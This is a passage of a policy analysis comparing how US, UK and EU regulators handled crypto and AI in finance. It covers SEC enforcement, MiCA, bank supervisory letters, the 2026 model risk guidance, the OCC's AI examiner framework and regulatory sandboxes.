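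The SEC brought only 13 new crypto cases in 2025, five of them before Gensler left in January. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement Declined in First Year of Atkins Administration* shows that all eight cases brought under the new leadership alleged fraud. After more than a decade of cases, the SEC had still not obtained a final ruling on whether the largest American crypto exchange had been trading securities.

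### Did the firms know?

Critics say the SEC punished companies for breaking rules it would not explain. Judge Stephanos Bibas, who agreed with Ambro but wrote separately, made this argument in the most detail. The SEC sued Coinbase and its rival Binance one day apart in June 2023. It named six tokens as securities only in the Coinbase suit and three others only in the Binance suit, although both exchanges listed all nine. Some brokers accepted Gensler's public invitation to "come in and register", then learned that they could deal only in bitcoin and ether among crypto-assets. Coinbase screened tokens with a questionnaire based on the Howey test, and the SEC used it as evidence that the company had known the law.

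Gensler's own statements also support the critics. In May 2021 he told Congress that crypto exchanges had no regulatory framework at either the SEC or the CFTC, and that only Congress could really fix this. By August he said there was "actually a lot of clarity" about whether securities law applied to crypto. Hester Peirce, a commissioner who voted against many of the cases, said in 2024 that, as a result, people who took risks were punished and cautious people never tried.

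The SEC's defenders answer that the agency had announced its position in the DAO report in 2017 and that companies disliked it. Gurbir Grewal, then the agency's enforcement director, said in 2024 that the industry simply wanted "a different set of rules" from everyone else, and that one court after another had rejected its arguments. Court rulings give his argument some support. Greenberg Traurig notes that the SEC had won against three other token issuers, Kik, Telegram and LBRY, before Ripple. Torres herself rejected Ripple's claim that it had lacked notice about its institutional sales. The SEC's complaint alleges that Ripple received legal advice in 2012 that XRP could count as an investment contract, ignored it, and then raised at least $1.38 billion.

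Officials' speeches are also weaker evidence than the critics suggest. Ambro observed that individual commissioners do not speak for the SEC, and that Coinbase had said so too. In its February 2021 filing to list its shares, the company warned investors that such statements were not official policy and were not binding.

Each side is right about a different kind of transaction. A company that sold new tokens after July 2017 to finance its own plans had fair warning, and the courts mostly agreed. An exchange that listed tokens years later, when anyone might be the seller, did not have the same warning. Two judges in the same courthouse reached opposite conclusions about such sales within three weeks. The SEC could have reduced the uncertainty without writing a full set of rules. Bibas suggested that it might state its position on crypto-assets unequivocally. But at the hearing in September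 2024, the SEC's lawyer would not say whether bitcoin was a security, although Gensler had called it a "non-security commodity" that January.

### Writing rules for crypto

New York decided early to write new rules. In June 2015 the state's Department of Financial Services adopted the BitLicense, the first full set of rules for crypto companies in any US state. Any business that stores, transmits, exchanges or issues "virtual currency" for customers in New York needs a licence. Shops that accept bitcoin and people who only write software do not need one. A licensed company must hold enough capital, keep customers' crypto in full, run cybersecurity and anti-money-laundering programmes, and get written approval before offering a materially new product.

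The department did not have to decide whether a token was a security, because the duties follow from holding other people's assets. Companies knew what they had to do, but many thought it cost too much. The exchange Kraken and several smaller companies left New York in August 2015 rather than apply. Others waited a long time for a licence. Circle got the first in September 2015, but Coinbase did not get one until January 2017. In 2020 the department added a conditional licence for newcomers that work with an established licensee, in effect conceding that the original entry requirements were too heavy for small companies.

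The European Union started later and covered much more. The European Commission proposed its crypto regulation, MiCA, in September 2020, partly in response to Facebook's plan for Libra. MiCA divides tokens into three groups: stablecoins tied to one official currency, stablecoins tied to other assets or a mixture, and all other tokens. Issuers of tokens in the last group generally have to publish a "white paper" describing the token and its risks and send it to the national authority, which does not approve it in advance. An exchange licensed in one member state can serve customers in all of them.

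MiCA applies only to tokens that are not already "financial instruments" under older EU law. Someone still has to decide which tokens those are, the same question that troubled American courts, and the European Securities and Markets Authority had to write guidelines on how to do it. A mistake does less harm, however, because the EU, unlike the United States, has a rulebook for both kinds of token.

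MiCA's main weakness was that it took so long. More than four years passed between the Commission's proposal and full application at the end of 2024, and the 2022 crash happened in between. MiCA also reflects the market as its drafters saw it in 2020. It does not cover crypto lending (the business of Celsius and BlockFi) or services that run without an intermediary. A legislature can add these later, but only by going through the legislative process again.

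Waiting also caused problems. The SEC paid little attention to whether tokens were securities until 2017, about eight years after people began trading bitcoin, and then brought relatively few cases while thousands of token sales went ahead. By the time it turned to the exchanges, they had millions of customers. A finding that they had been illegal all along would have been far more disruptive than a clear statement in 2018.

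### Old rules and new AI tools

American financial regulators have mostly told firms that existing rules apply to AI. In June 2024, FINRA, the self-regulatory body for brokers, reminded brokers in Regulatory Notice 24-09 that its rules are meant to be technology-neutral and apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. For example, if a broker uses a language model to review its employees' emails, its supervisory procedures should deal with the model's accuracy and reliability. A chatbot's messages to customers must meet the same standards as a human's. The rules apply whether the broker built the tool or bought it. FINRA added no new duties and invited firms to ask when they were unsure how a rule applied.

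CFTC staff followed in December 2024 with Letter 24-17, which lists existing requirements that a firm's use of AI might affect. For instance, an exchange that uses AI to watch for market manipulation must still meet its ordinary duty to detect it. In *Remarks of Commissioner Kristin Johnson* (2025), Johnson described the letter as based on principles common to all the markets the CFTC supervises. She wanted the agency to go further, with an enforcement task force on AI-based fraud and more money to train supervisory staff.

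This approach resembles the DAO report, in which the SEC told people that existing law applied regardless of the technology. The resemblance is not evidence that regulators carried a habit over from crypto, since technology neutrality is older than both. In crypto, applying existing law meant regulating companies that believed they were outside the regulatory perimeter, whereas brokers and futures exchanges that use AI are already inside it and know which regulator they answer to. They may be unsure how much testing is enough, but few can argue that they had no notice that the rules applied.

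The SEC tried to write a new rule in July 2023, when it proposed that brokers and investment advisers address conflicts of interest in their use of "predictive data analytics". Suppose a trading app earns money from every trade, and its software learns which notifications make each customer trade more. Under existing law, the broker can often deal with a conflict by disclosing it and limiting its effects. The proposal would have required firms to eliminate any conflict that put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's, or neutralise its effect. The SEC argued mainly that software can exploit a conflict across millions of customers at once, and that a written disclosure does little good when the software keeps changing what it does.

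The difficulty was the proposal's scope, which covered almost any method of predicting or guiding investment behaviour. Critics said this would include an ordinary spreadsheet. The proposal was also hard to reconcile with technology neutrality, because a salesperson with the same incentive would have faced a milder rule. At an SEC roundtable in March 2025, Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw, who was more worried about AI than her colleagues, acknowledged the criticism that the proposal was too broad and described the event as a "reset", according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC Hosts Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2025). The acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, called for a "technology-neutral approach".

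Peirce was blunter in her speech to the roundtable, published as the SEC's *Artificial Fears and Human Intelligence*. She said the Commission had fallen victim to sensationalism and had tried to regulate "broadly and clumsily". She did not rule out new rules, but wanted the agency to identify a particular problem before it acted and to explain why regulation would solve it. She had taken a similar position on crypto. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *An SEC Commissioner's Thoughts on Regulating Blockchain and Crypto* (2024) reports that in June 2024 she said many colleagues' scepticism was often justified but did not suit a technology-neutral regulator. The SEC withdrew the analytics proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others.

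Under Gensler, the SEC proposed AI rules that brokers and advisers had not asked for, and five months later refused to write rules that crypto companies had requested. Withdrawing the AI proposal left a smaller gap than the lack of crypto rules did, because a broker must still act in a customer's best interest when it recommends an investment. The gap concerns nudges that fall short of a recommendation, such as a well-timed alert or on-screen confetti after a trade. A short rule on those nudges would have met Peirce's test better than one that covered nearly all software.

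### Britain's reliance on existing rules

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said it does not plan extra rules for AI, arguing that detailed rules on such a fast-moving technology would soon be out of date. It relies mainly on two existing regimes. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a firm's business, including any AI those parts use.

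In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this approach, finding that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm by taking a "wait-and-see" position. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on what senior managers must do to show that they took reasonable care. It did not demand an AI law. The Bank replied that it had already taken active steps to assess the risks from AI, and the FCA said it had already done extensive work to help firms use AI safely.

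The authorities are right that relying on existing law is different from doing nothing. A bank that misleads customers through a chatbot already breaks the Consumer Duty. But the committee found a problem similar to the one Coinbase complained about, that the SEC told companies the law applied without telling them how. An executive can be personally liable for an AI system that an outside company built and that the firm may not understand in depth, so the executive needs to know whether relying on the supplier's assurances counts as reasonable care. The FCA could answer that in a few pages of worked examples, which it could revise far more easily than Parliament could amend a statute.

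### A refused loan

Suppose an American bank buys a credit model from a software company. A self-employed woman applies to the bank for a personal loan. The model scores her just below the bank's minimum, mainly because her income varies from month to month, and the bank turns her down.

Most of the law that applies when a bank uses an AI model to refuse credit dates from the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, generally give the bank 30 days to notify the applicant. The bank must state the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough, so the bank has to find out what lowered the score. If it cannot get that information from the model, it cannot lawfully use the model to refuse the applicant. The duty as written covers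 neural networks, although its drafters had simple scorecards in mind.

| Duty | The bank | The model's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Give the applicant specific reasons | Yes | No, unless it regularly takes part in the lending decisions |
| Not discriminate by race, sex, religion, age and similar grounds | Yes, even if it bought the model | No, with the same exception |
| Tell her if a credit report contributed to the refusal, and who supplied it | Yes | No |
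| Keep data about her accurate and investigate her disputes | Partly, for data the bank reports to credit bureaus | Only if it compiles and sells reports on consumers, as a credit bureau does |
| Answer to bank examiners | Yes | Only for services it performs for the bank |

The software company usually owes the applicant nothing under these laws, and its duties are to the bank, under their contract. If it built its product on another developer's language model, that developer is even further removed from the applicant and may not know that anyone is using its model for lending.

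The exceptions depend on what the maker does. A company that only supplies software is outside Regulation B, but one that regularly helps decide who gets credit counts as a creditor. Some services fall between the two, for example when a supplier sets the cut-off score and the bank almost always follows it. As with the Howey test, the law is settled but the facts are hard to classify.

European law also places duties on companies that supply lenders with credit scores and scoring systems. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company that had argued that only the lender made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The scoring company therefore has duties to the applicant too. The EU's AI Act also treats systems that assess people's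 creditworthiness as high-risk and requires their providers to manage risks, document the system and allow for human oversight. Those requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

In the United States, most of the pressure on a model's maker comes from its customers. A bank that must give reasons for its credit decisions will prefer a model that can supply them, and if several companies sell credit models, those whose models can't will lose customers. The pressure is much weaker when a bank depends on one of a few large developers for a general-purpose model.

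## Writing guidance and supervisory letters

Bank supervisors can change what banks do without writing a rule. American law forbids "unsafe or unsound" banking practices but does not list them, so examiners have a lot of room to decide what the phrase covers. After each examination they write a confidential report and rate the bank. A poor rating can hold up a merger or a new branch, and most banks fix what examiners complain about long before anyone threatens a formal order.

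The agencies steer many banks at once by publishing guidance on how they read the law or what they consider good practice. Unlike a rule, guidance does not bind banks, and in 2021 the federal agencies wrote into their regulations that examiners would not criticise a bank simply for departing from it. Banks mostly follow it anyway, because the agencies that write it also rate them.

### A bank that wanted to hold bitcoin

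In early 2020, lawyers for a national bank that wanted to hold bitcoin for clients such as investment funds could not be sure that the law allowed it. Holding bitcoin means keeping the secret keys that move the coins. If the bank loses a key, the coins can never be recovered, and a thief who copies it can empty the account in minutes.

In July 2020 the OCC, which supervises national banks, concluded in Interpretive Letter 1170 that a bank could hold customers' cryptographic keys if it managed the risks properly. Its lawyers reasoned that banks had always kept customers' valuables, first in vaults and later as electronic records, and that holding keys was another form of the same service. The letter came less than two months after Brian Brooks, previously the chief legal officer of Coinbase, became the agency's acting head.

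In November 2021, under a new acting head, Michael Hsu, the OCC issued Interpretive Letter 1179. The letter kept the legal conclusion but required a bank to describe its plans to its supervisory office, show that it had adequate controls, and wait for a written "non-objection" before starting. The OCC set no deadline for its own reply.

The requirement to ask first did not apply to banks that had already started. U.S. Bank, a large national bank, was exempt because it had launched bitcoin custody for investment funds about seven weeks earlier. It still suspended the service in 2022, after SEC staff published accounting guidance that made custody far more expensive for banks. It resumed the service in September 2025, after the SEC had withdrawn that guidance.

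On 3 January 2023, weeks after FTX failed, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer, the FDIC, told banks in a joint statement that issuing or owning crypto-assets on open networks was "highly likely to be inconsistent with safe and sound banking practices". This did not apply to the imaginary bank, which wanted only to hold coins for its customers. The agencies also wrote that they neither prohibited nor discouraged banks from serving any particular type of customer. But they promised a "careful and cautious approach" to banks' crypto plans, and in February they warned that crypto companies might suddenly withdraw their deposits, so a bank still waiting for its non-objection had little reason to expect quick approval.

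In March 2025, again under new leadership, the OCC abolished the non-objection step with Interpretive Letter 1183 and withdrew from both joint statements. Within seven weeks, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve dropped their notification requirements too, so banks could again start crypto activities without asking a regulator first, as in 2020. That July, the three agencies published a new joint statement on holding crypto for customers, which explained how existing duties applied and added no new ones.

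### The FDIC's pause letters

Unlike the imaginary bank, banks supervised by the FDIC, which oversees most smaller state-chartered banks, often could not read the letters that governed them. Between March 2022 and May 2023 the FDIC sent 25 private letters to 24 banks, asking them to pause their crypto plans or not to expand them. In one of the first, its staff wrote, "We respectfully ask that you pause all crypto asset-related activity." They added that the FDIC would later tell all its banks what it expected of them. Some of the plans were modest, such as letting customers buy bitcoin from an outside company through the bank's app.

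The FDIC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reviewed this process in October 2023 and found two main failings. The FDIC had not assessed how significant the risks of crypto were, so it had no good basis for deciding how strict to be. It had also set no timetable for reviewing the banks' answers and had not told them what would end a review. The Inspector General warned that this could unintentionally hold back innovation. The FDIC accepted both recommendations.

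The report disclosed the letters' existence but not their text. History Associates, a research firm working for Coinbase, asked for copies under the Freedom of Information Act and sued in June 2024 when the FDIC refused. The agency released heavily redacted copies that December under a court order. Judge Ana Reyes doubted that the FDIC had made a good-faith effort to black out only what the law protected, and the agency released copies with fewer redactions in January 2025.

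In February 2025 the FDIC released 175 more documents. Travis Hill, its new acting chairman, said that banks' requests had met "almost universally" with resistance and that most banks had stopped trying. Hill had criticised the policy for years, so he was not a neutral reader. The letters show that the FDIC stopped banks from offering crypto services, but not that it ordered banks to close crypto companies' accounts, which was the crypto industry's more serious accusation.

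### Fast, private and easy to undo

The OCC took four positions on crypto in about the time the European Union needed for MiCA. Speed had advantages. Bitcoin cost around $40,000 when the FDIC sent its first letters and less than $17,000 at the end of that year. Some customers who could not buy it through their bank probably avoided a large loss, although they could still have bought it on an exchange.

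Confidentiality is useful in bank supervision because depositors might rush to withdraw their money if they learned that examiners doubted their bank. But this hardly justifies keeping a general policy on a technology secret. The FDIC could have announced that it wanted all its banks to wait, explained why and said when it would decide, without revealing anything about any particular bank.

Secrecy also made it hard to tell whether the agencies treated banks alike. In October 2022, while the FDIC was sending pause letters, BNY Mellon, whose federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve, began holding bitcoin and ether for selected clients. BNY Mellon was one of the world's largest custodians and may well have been better prepared than a small bank with a new app. But a small bank with a pause letter could not know what BNY Mellon had shown its supervisor, or whether better controls would have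 changed the FDIC's answer.

The positions were easy to reverse because each depended on a letter or statement that the next agency head could withdraw. The end of the non-objection step still depends on a letter, but the agencies' new leaders made another of their changes harder to undo. In March 2025 the OCC stopped examining banks for "reputation risk", the danger that a customer or line of business would damage a bank's good name. Critics had accused examiners of using this concept to steer banks away from crypto. In April 2026 the OCC and the FDIC put the change in a formal rule, so a successor would have to go through rulemaking to reverse it.

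### The model risk guidance

The main guidance for AI predated supervisors' interest in crypto, so it did not come from their work on crypto. The OCC and the Federal Reserve published it in April 2011. It covered model risk management, the checks a bank applies to the quantitative models it relies on. The FDIC adopted it in 2017.

A bank might use a model to predict how many credit card customers will stop paying. People who did not build the model but have the authority to force changes examine its design and data. The bank then compares its predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 3 per cent of a group would default and 6 per cent did, the bank has to adjust or replace it. The bank also keeps a list of its models and keeps monitoring them after launch.

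These checks work almost as well for a machine-learning model that predicts defaults as for an older formula, because both produce a number that the bank can compare with an outcome. Supervisors later applied the guidance more widely. In 2021, for instance, the agencies explained how it related to the software banks use to detect money laundering.

A language model that answers customers' questions fits less well. It doesn't produce a single figure to compare with an outcome, it can give different answers to the same question, and the supplier may update it without the bank's involvement. Some of the checks still work if the bank changes how it does them. For example, staff can grade a sample of answers every week and compare the error rate with that of human employees.

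On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, has the same text as the guidance the OCC issued with its Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance keeps the main checks and applies them to statistical models and AI, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". For those systems, the agencies say only that a bank's general risk management should determine what controls they need.

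The agencies also loosened the guidance by stating that they expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act against a bank if its poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the agencies plan to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

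Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, explained the exclusion ten days later in a speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). She said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance "beyond its original purpose" and that fast-changing technologies might need a different approach. She expected banks to rely on their other risk management practices in ways that would encourage innovation. She said the agencies were also rewriting their guidance on outside suppliers, which she called vague.

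Bowman's first reason is persuasive, since a bank gains little by testing a chatbot with methods designed for models that predict defaults. The speed of change is a weaker reason for leaving generative AI out altogether, because supervisors can also revise guidance often, as the OCC decided to do seven months later. In the meantime, banks had almost no federal guidance for agents that could move customers' money, although they had detailed guidance for the models that set credit card limits.

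### Questions in the examination room

Examiners kept asking about generative AI after April. Reuters reported in June that regulators were pressing banks on data access, governance and outside vendors (The Financial Express, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, 2026). A version of the story in The Daily Record (2026) cites a source who said AI came up in every bank examination, in writing and in conversation. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, adds that examiners asked about "kill switches", which let a bank shut a system down immediately.

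Reuters' sources, who stayed anonymous because the discussions were private, said the regulators were trying to understand how banks used AI and were not yet prescribing anything. This is much milder than a pause letter, but a bank whose examiner asks about a kill switch will probably build one, and it can't easily find out whether other banks' examiners asked the same thing.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

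In November 2026 the OCC published considerations that its examiners may use when they review banks' use of AI. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54, introduces the framework, which covers AI in ordinary business such as lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components, ranging from privacy to internal audit, under six "pillars".

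The right-hand column of the table illustrates how the pillars might apply to an AI agent that handles complaints about overdraft fees and can refund up to $50 without approval.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | It may read one customer's account and refund fees up to $50, and nothing else |
| Risk | What follows if it gets something wrong | Each error is small and easy to correct, but there could be thousands |
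| Control | What prevents a wrong or unauthorised action | The software blocks larger refunds until an employee approves them |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named manager gets an alert if refunds suddenly rise |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | Staff can switch the agent off and handle complaints themselves |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls work | Testers submit false complaints, and auditors check the results |

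The framework's most useful idea is the OCC's suggestion that banks sort their AI systems into risk tiers by what could go wrong, how much decision-making the bank has handed over and how closely people supervise the system, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

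Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's guide to the framework, lists further factors a bank might consider, including whether it can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are, whether it can explain the result, and which other systems depend on the AI system. The higher the stakes, the stronger the case for having a person approve each action before it happens ("human in the loop"). For less risky uses, it may be enough to have a person watch the system and be able to step in ("human on the loop").

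If the bank also let the refund agent close accounts, the agent's risk would rise even though the model had not changed. This approach should also stay useful longer than one based on a technical definition of advanced AI, which a new model could make obsolete within months. One weakness is that a more capable agent may use its permissions in ways the bank did not foresee, so a bank that changes the model should reassess the risk even if the task stays the same. The framework allows for this by suggesting a new assessment after any material change.

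Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. The OCC's central principle, that a bank's controls "could increase" with the possible consequences of failure, is not a requirement. Examiners are to adapt their work to the bank's size and to how much each use of AI matters.

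Banks will probably still study it closely. Morrison Foerster advises that it gives them insight into what examiners may consider. The treatment of risk appetite, a board's statement of how much risk it will accept, shows how a suggestion can become an expectation. The OCC states that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for AI, but the governance component, as Morrison Foerster describes it, includes the possibility that the board will set one. A cautious bank may well write one in case an examiner asks for it.

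The framework also restores some of what the agencies left out in April. The OCC suggests that certain principles of model risk management may be "instructive" for generative and agentic systems, if banks adapt them to models that change often and do not always give the same answer. This is more sensible than applying the old guidance in full or leaving these systems out.

The OCC's vocabulary is likely to confuse readers. The framework follows President Trump's September 2026 executive order in using "super intelligence" for what American law calls artificial intelligence. Most people who write about AI use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but the OCC's term covers even the simple payment program in its example. The OCC also disclosed that it had prepared the framework with the help of "SI", and that a person had reviewed, edited and approved the text.

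### The FSB's menu and the states' questions

The OCC's framework guides only examiners of national banks. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, although most of the very largest have national charters. In September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use. Publishing them in advance helps small banks most, because they can prepare answers without hiring a consultant to guess what an examiner will ask.

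The FSB wrote for financial firms of all kinds, including insurers and asset managers. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which it put out for comment in June, proposes twelve practices:

- **Running the firm (1–4):** the board sets the direction and oversees it; the firm has policies for managing AI risk; people know what they are accountable for; and staff keep learning.
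- **Managing each use of AI (5–10):** the firm assesses how much the use matters, chooses a suitable model, looks after the data, considers how far it can explain the results, tests and monitors performance, and provides human oversight.
- **Security and suppliers (11–12):** the firm manages cyber risks and its dependence on outside companies.

The FSB published the final report in October. It still contained twelve practices, according to *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026).

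Most of this overlaps with the OCC's framework. The FSB is more specific about explanations, advising firms to choose a more explainable model where they can and to add other controls where they can't. It also points out that avoiding AI has risks, because a firm without it may be slower to detect fraud. Some of the practices come with case studies from firms, which make them easier to apply than the OCC's general descriptions.

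| | Written for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (April 2026) | Mainly US banks with over $30 billion in assets; excludes generative and agentic AI | Guidance; no criticism for failing to follow it |
| State supervisors' questions (September 2026) | Examiners of state-chartered banks | Examiners may use them |
| FSB sound practices (October 2026) | Boards and managers of all types of financial firm | A "menu", not an international standard |
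| OCC framework (November 2026) | Examiners of national banks | A resource for examiners; sets no expectations for banks |

None of the four creates a binding duty. Bowman may be part of the reason, since she both chairs the FSB committee responsible for the sound practices and oversees supervision at the Federal Reserve. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden nevertheless expects the FSB's practices to influence supervisors and recommends that financial institutions compare their own governance with them. Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not design the practices for the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, although some would help with those risks.

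### Freedom or guesswork

Lawyers and bankers disagree about whether the gap in SR 26-2 helped banks. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new guidance as promoting greater flexibility. On this view, banks know their own systems best, and early guidance would have locked in practices suited to last year's models. Examiners also have other means of dealing with a reckless bank. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, similarly argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (September 2026) that examiners can use their existing tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

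Others thought the lack of guidance left banks to guess. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column, argues that bankers have to work out many of the problems of agentic AI themselves. It cites research by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left large gaps in cover. The percentage is of little use to a bank, because hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, makes the stronger point that banks remain responsible for the risks even without guidance.

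Large banks can manage without much help. JPMorganChase told the FSB that it was adapting its own controls for AI agents. It described giving each agent an identity and only the access it needs, recording what the agent does, requiring escalation for riskier actions, and building in circuit breakers and human overrides. Much of this is also in the OCC's framework. A community bank with a few technology staff can't build all of that and will depend on what its supplier offers. Such banks most need guidance on good practice, so they benefit least from the extra freedom.

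The crypto years also suggest that when regulators leave something out of written guidance, they still supervise it, but more of that supervision happens in private conversations, where banks cannot compare the answers they get. Uncertainty has a different effect on AI, however. Banks that got no reply to their crypto plans did not start, which mainly hurt the banks themselves and customers who wanted the service. When a bank is unsure about its AI controls, it usually carries on, and if the controls are poor, some of the harm falls on its customers.

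The documents published since September have filled much of the gap by showing banks what examiners may ask, but banks still do not know how good an answer has to be. For example, they do not know how much testing is enough for an agent that refunds a $50 fee, or how much more is needed for one that turns down a loan. Examiners see many banks' answers to such questions. The OCC plans to update its framework regularly, and it could add examples of good and bad answers without naming the banks. If the FDIC had published such examples for crypto in 2022, the 24 banks would have known what they had to fix.

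## Running innovation hubs and sandboxes

Supervisors who are unsure how to treat a new product can learn about it from the companies developing it. Since about 2015, many have set up schemes to do this and to help the companies. The schemes differ mainly in whether a company still has to follow the ordinary rules.

| Scheme | What a company gets | Ordinary rules | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation hub | Answers from staff who know the rules | Apply in full | The CFTC's LabCFTC |
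| Sandbox | A supervised trial with real customers, within limits | Apply, but the supervisor may relax some for the trial | The FCA's Regulatory Sandbox |
| Pilot regime | Exemptions that the legislature has written into law | Apply, except where the company has an exemption | The EU's DLT Pilot Regime |

Agencies use the terms "innovation hub" and "sandbox" loosely, and some "sandboxes" offer only advice or computing power. This matters because relaxing a rule can expose customers to harm, which advice rarely does.

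### The British sandbox, from application to exit

The FCA announced the first regulatory sandbox in November 2015. Ellis reports that 69 firms applied for the first round and the FCA accepted 24, including HSBC and Lloyds as well as start-ups (*FCA reveals identities of firms in its regulatory sandbox*). Other countries soon copied the idea. Ford and Ashkenazy count 73 financial sandboxes in 57 jurisdictions by November 2020 (*Is the innovation sandbox a regulatory multi-tool?*, 2022).

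A firm goes through the British sandbox in five steps:

1. **Application.** The firm has to meet the five criteria in the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*. Its product must be within the FCA's remit, genuinely new, good for consumers and ready to test, and the firm must need the FCA's support.
2. **Planning.** A case officer helps the firm prepare a test with clear objectives, limits and measures of success.
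3. **Permission.** A firm without a licence applies for a restricted one, which allows only the agreed test.
4. **Testing.** The firm tries the product on real customers, normally for about six months.
5. **Exit.** The firm sends the FCA a final report within three months. If it wants to carry on, it applies to have the restrictions lifted.

These steps come from the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*. An earlier version of the page allowed six to twelve months for a restricted licence, so a start-up could wait longer for permission than it spent testing.

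The safeguards depended on the product. CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox* describes trials of automated investment advice in which qualified advisers often checked the software's recommendations and the firm then corrected the algorithm. One firm sent customers an automatic report but told them not to act on it until they received a second message.

The FCA's October 2017 review of the sandbox's first year found that 75 per cent of participants had completed their tests and that 90 per cent of those were going on to a wider launch, according to Central Banking. So about two-thirds of all participants were moving to a wider launch. About 40 per cent of the firms in the 2018 group used distributed ledgers, but the FCA never limited the sandbox to that technology.

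### Advice from the American hubs

The two American market regulators opened hubs but did not relax any rules. The CFTC started LabCFTC in 2017. Its GuidePoint service gave companies a contact who helped them frame questions that CFTC staff could answer. The agency hoped these questions would show where its rules needed updating. Christopher Giancarlo, then the acting chairman, said that the staff would not judge business plans or give legal advice, according to WatersTechnology's *CFTC Sets Up Lab to Connect with Fintech Firms*.

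The SEC set up its Strategic Hub for Innovation and Financial Technology (FinHub) in 2018 under Valerie Szczepanik. According to Unlock Blockchain, FinHub dealt with distributed ledgers, automated investment advice and AI. Its staff wrote the 2019 list of factors for deciding whether a token was a security.

A company with a legally doubtful token had good reason to avoid FinHub, because explaining its product to the staff might give evidence to an agency that could sue it. Paul Atkins, who became SEC chairman in 2025, said he regretted that people often saw FinHub as an enforcement tool, according to Coinlive. He also thought it was too small, and in May 2025 he announced a plan to move its work into the SEC's other divisions, subject to approval by Congress (National Law Review).

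Innovation hubs run by agencies that also bring enforcement cases generally hear most from companies that are fairly confident they are acting legally. A supervisor can reduce this problem by promising not to pass what it hears to its enforcement staff, but it then has to decide what to do if a company describes a fraud.

### Three companies in the EU's pilot regime

Ordinary EU law requires one institution to run the market on which investors trade a share and another, the central securities depository, to record who owns it, but a distributed ledger could do both jobs at once. The EU's DLT Pilot Regime, which began on 23 March 2023, therefore allows a company to use a ledger to run a trading venue, a settlement system or a system that combines the two. National authorities can exempt the company from particular rules if it meets certain conditions.

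The law kept these markets small in case something went wrong. For example, they could admit a company's shares only if the company was worth less than €500 million, and the assets on any one ledger could not total more than €6 billion when a new asset was added.

Few companies applied to join the EU's DLT Pilot Regime. After a year, four had applied and none had been authorised, according to Funds Europe. The European Securities and Markets Authority was supposed to publish a report on the regime by then, but it told the EU institutions that it would not because there were no authorised companies to report on (ESMA, 2024). By the end of May 2025, 26 months after the regime began, three companies had been authorised and there was very little live trading.

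A&O Shearman's *ESMA report proposes amendments to DLT pilot regime for permanent adoption* (2025) summarises ESMA's explanation. The new ledgers did not connect easily with existing systems, the size limits were too tight, and companies lacked access to central bank money on the ledger. The last problem removes much of the technology's benefit. If a bond changes hands on a ledger in seconds but the buyer pays through a separate system, someone still has to match the payment with the bond, and one side may deliver before the other.

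The exemptions removed one obstacle but left others that the regime could not remove. This was a useful finding, but ESMA learned little about how safe ledger-based markets would be at scale, because there was too little trading to observe. DLA Piper's *ESMA suggests amendments to the DLT Pilot Regime to make it permanent* (2025) reports that ESMA still recommended making the regime permanent, loosening the limits and admitting more kinds of assets. Larger markets may well be necessary to attract companies, but the case for them rests on the expected benefits of ledgers, since the pilot produced hardly any evidence that ledgers work well.

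### Do sandbox firms raise more money?

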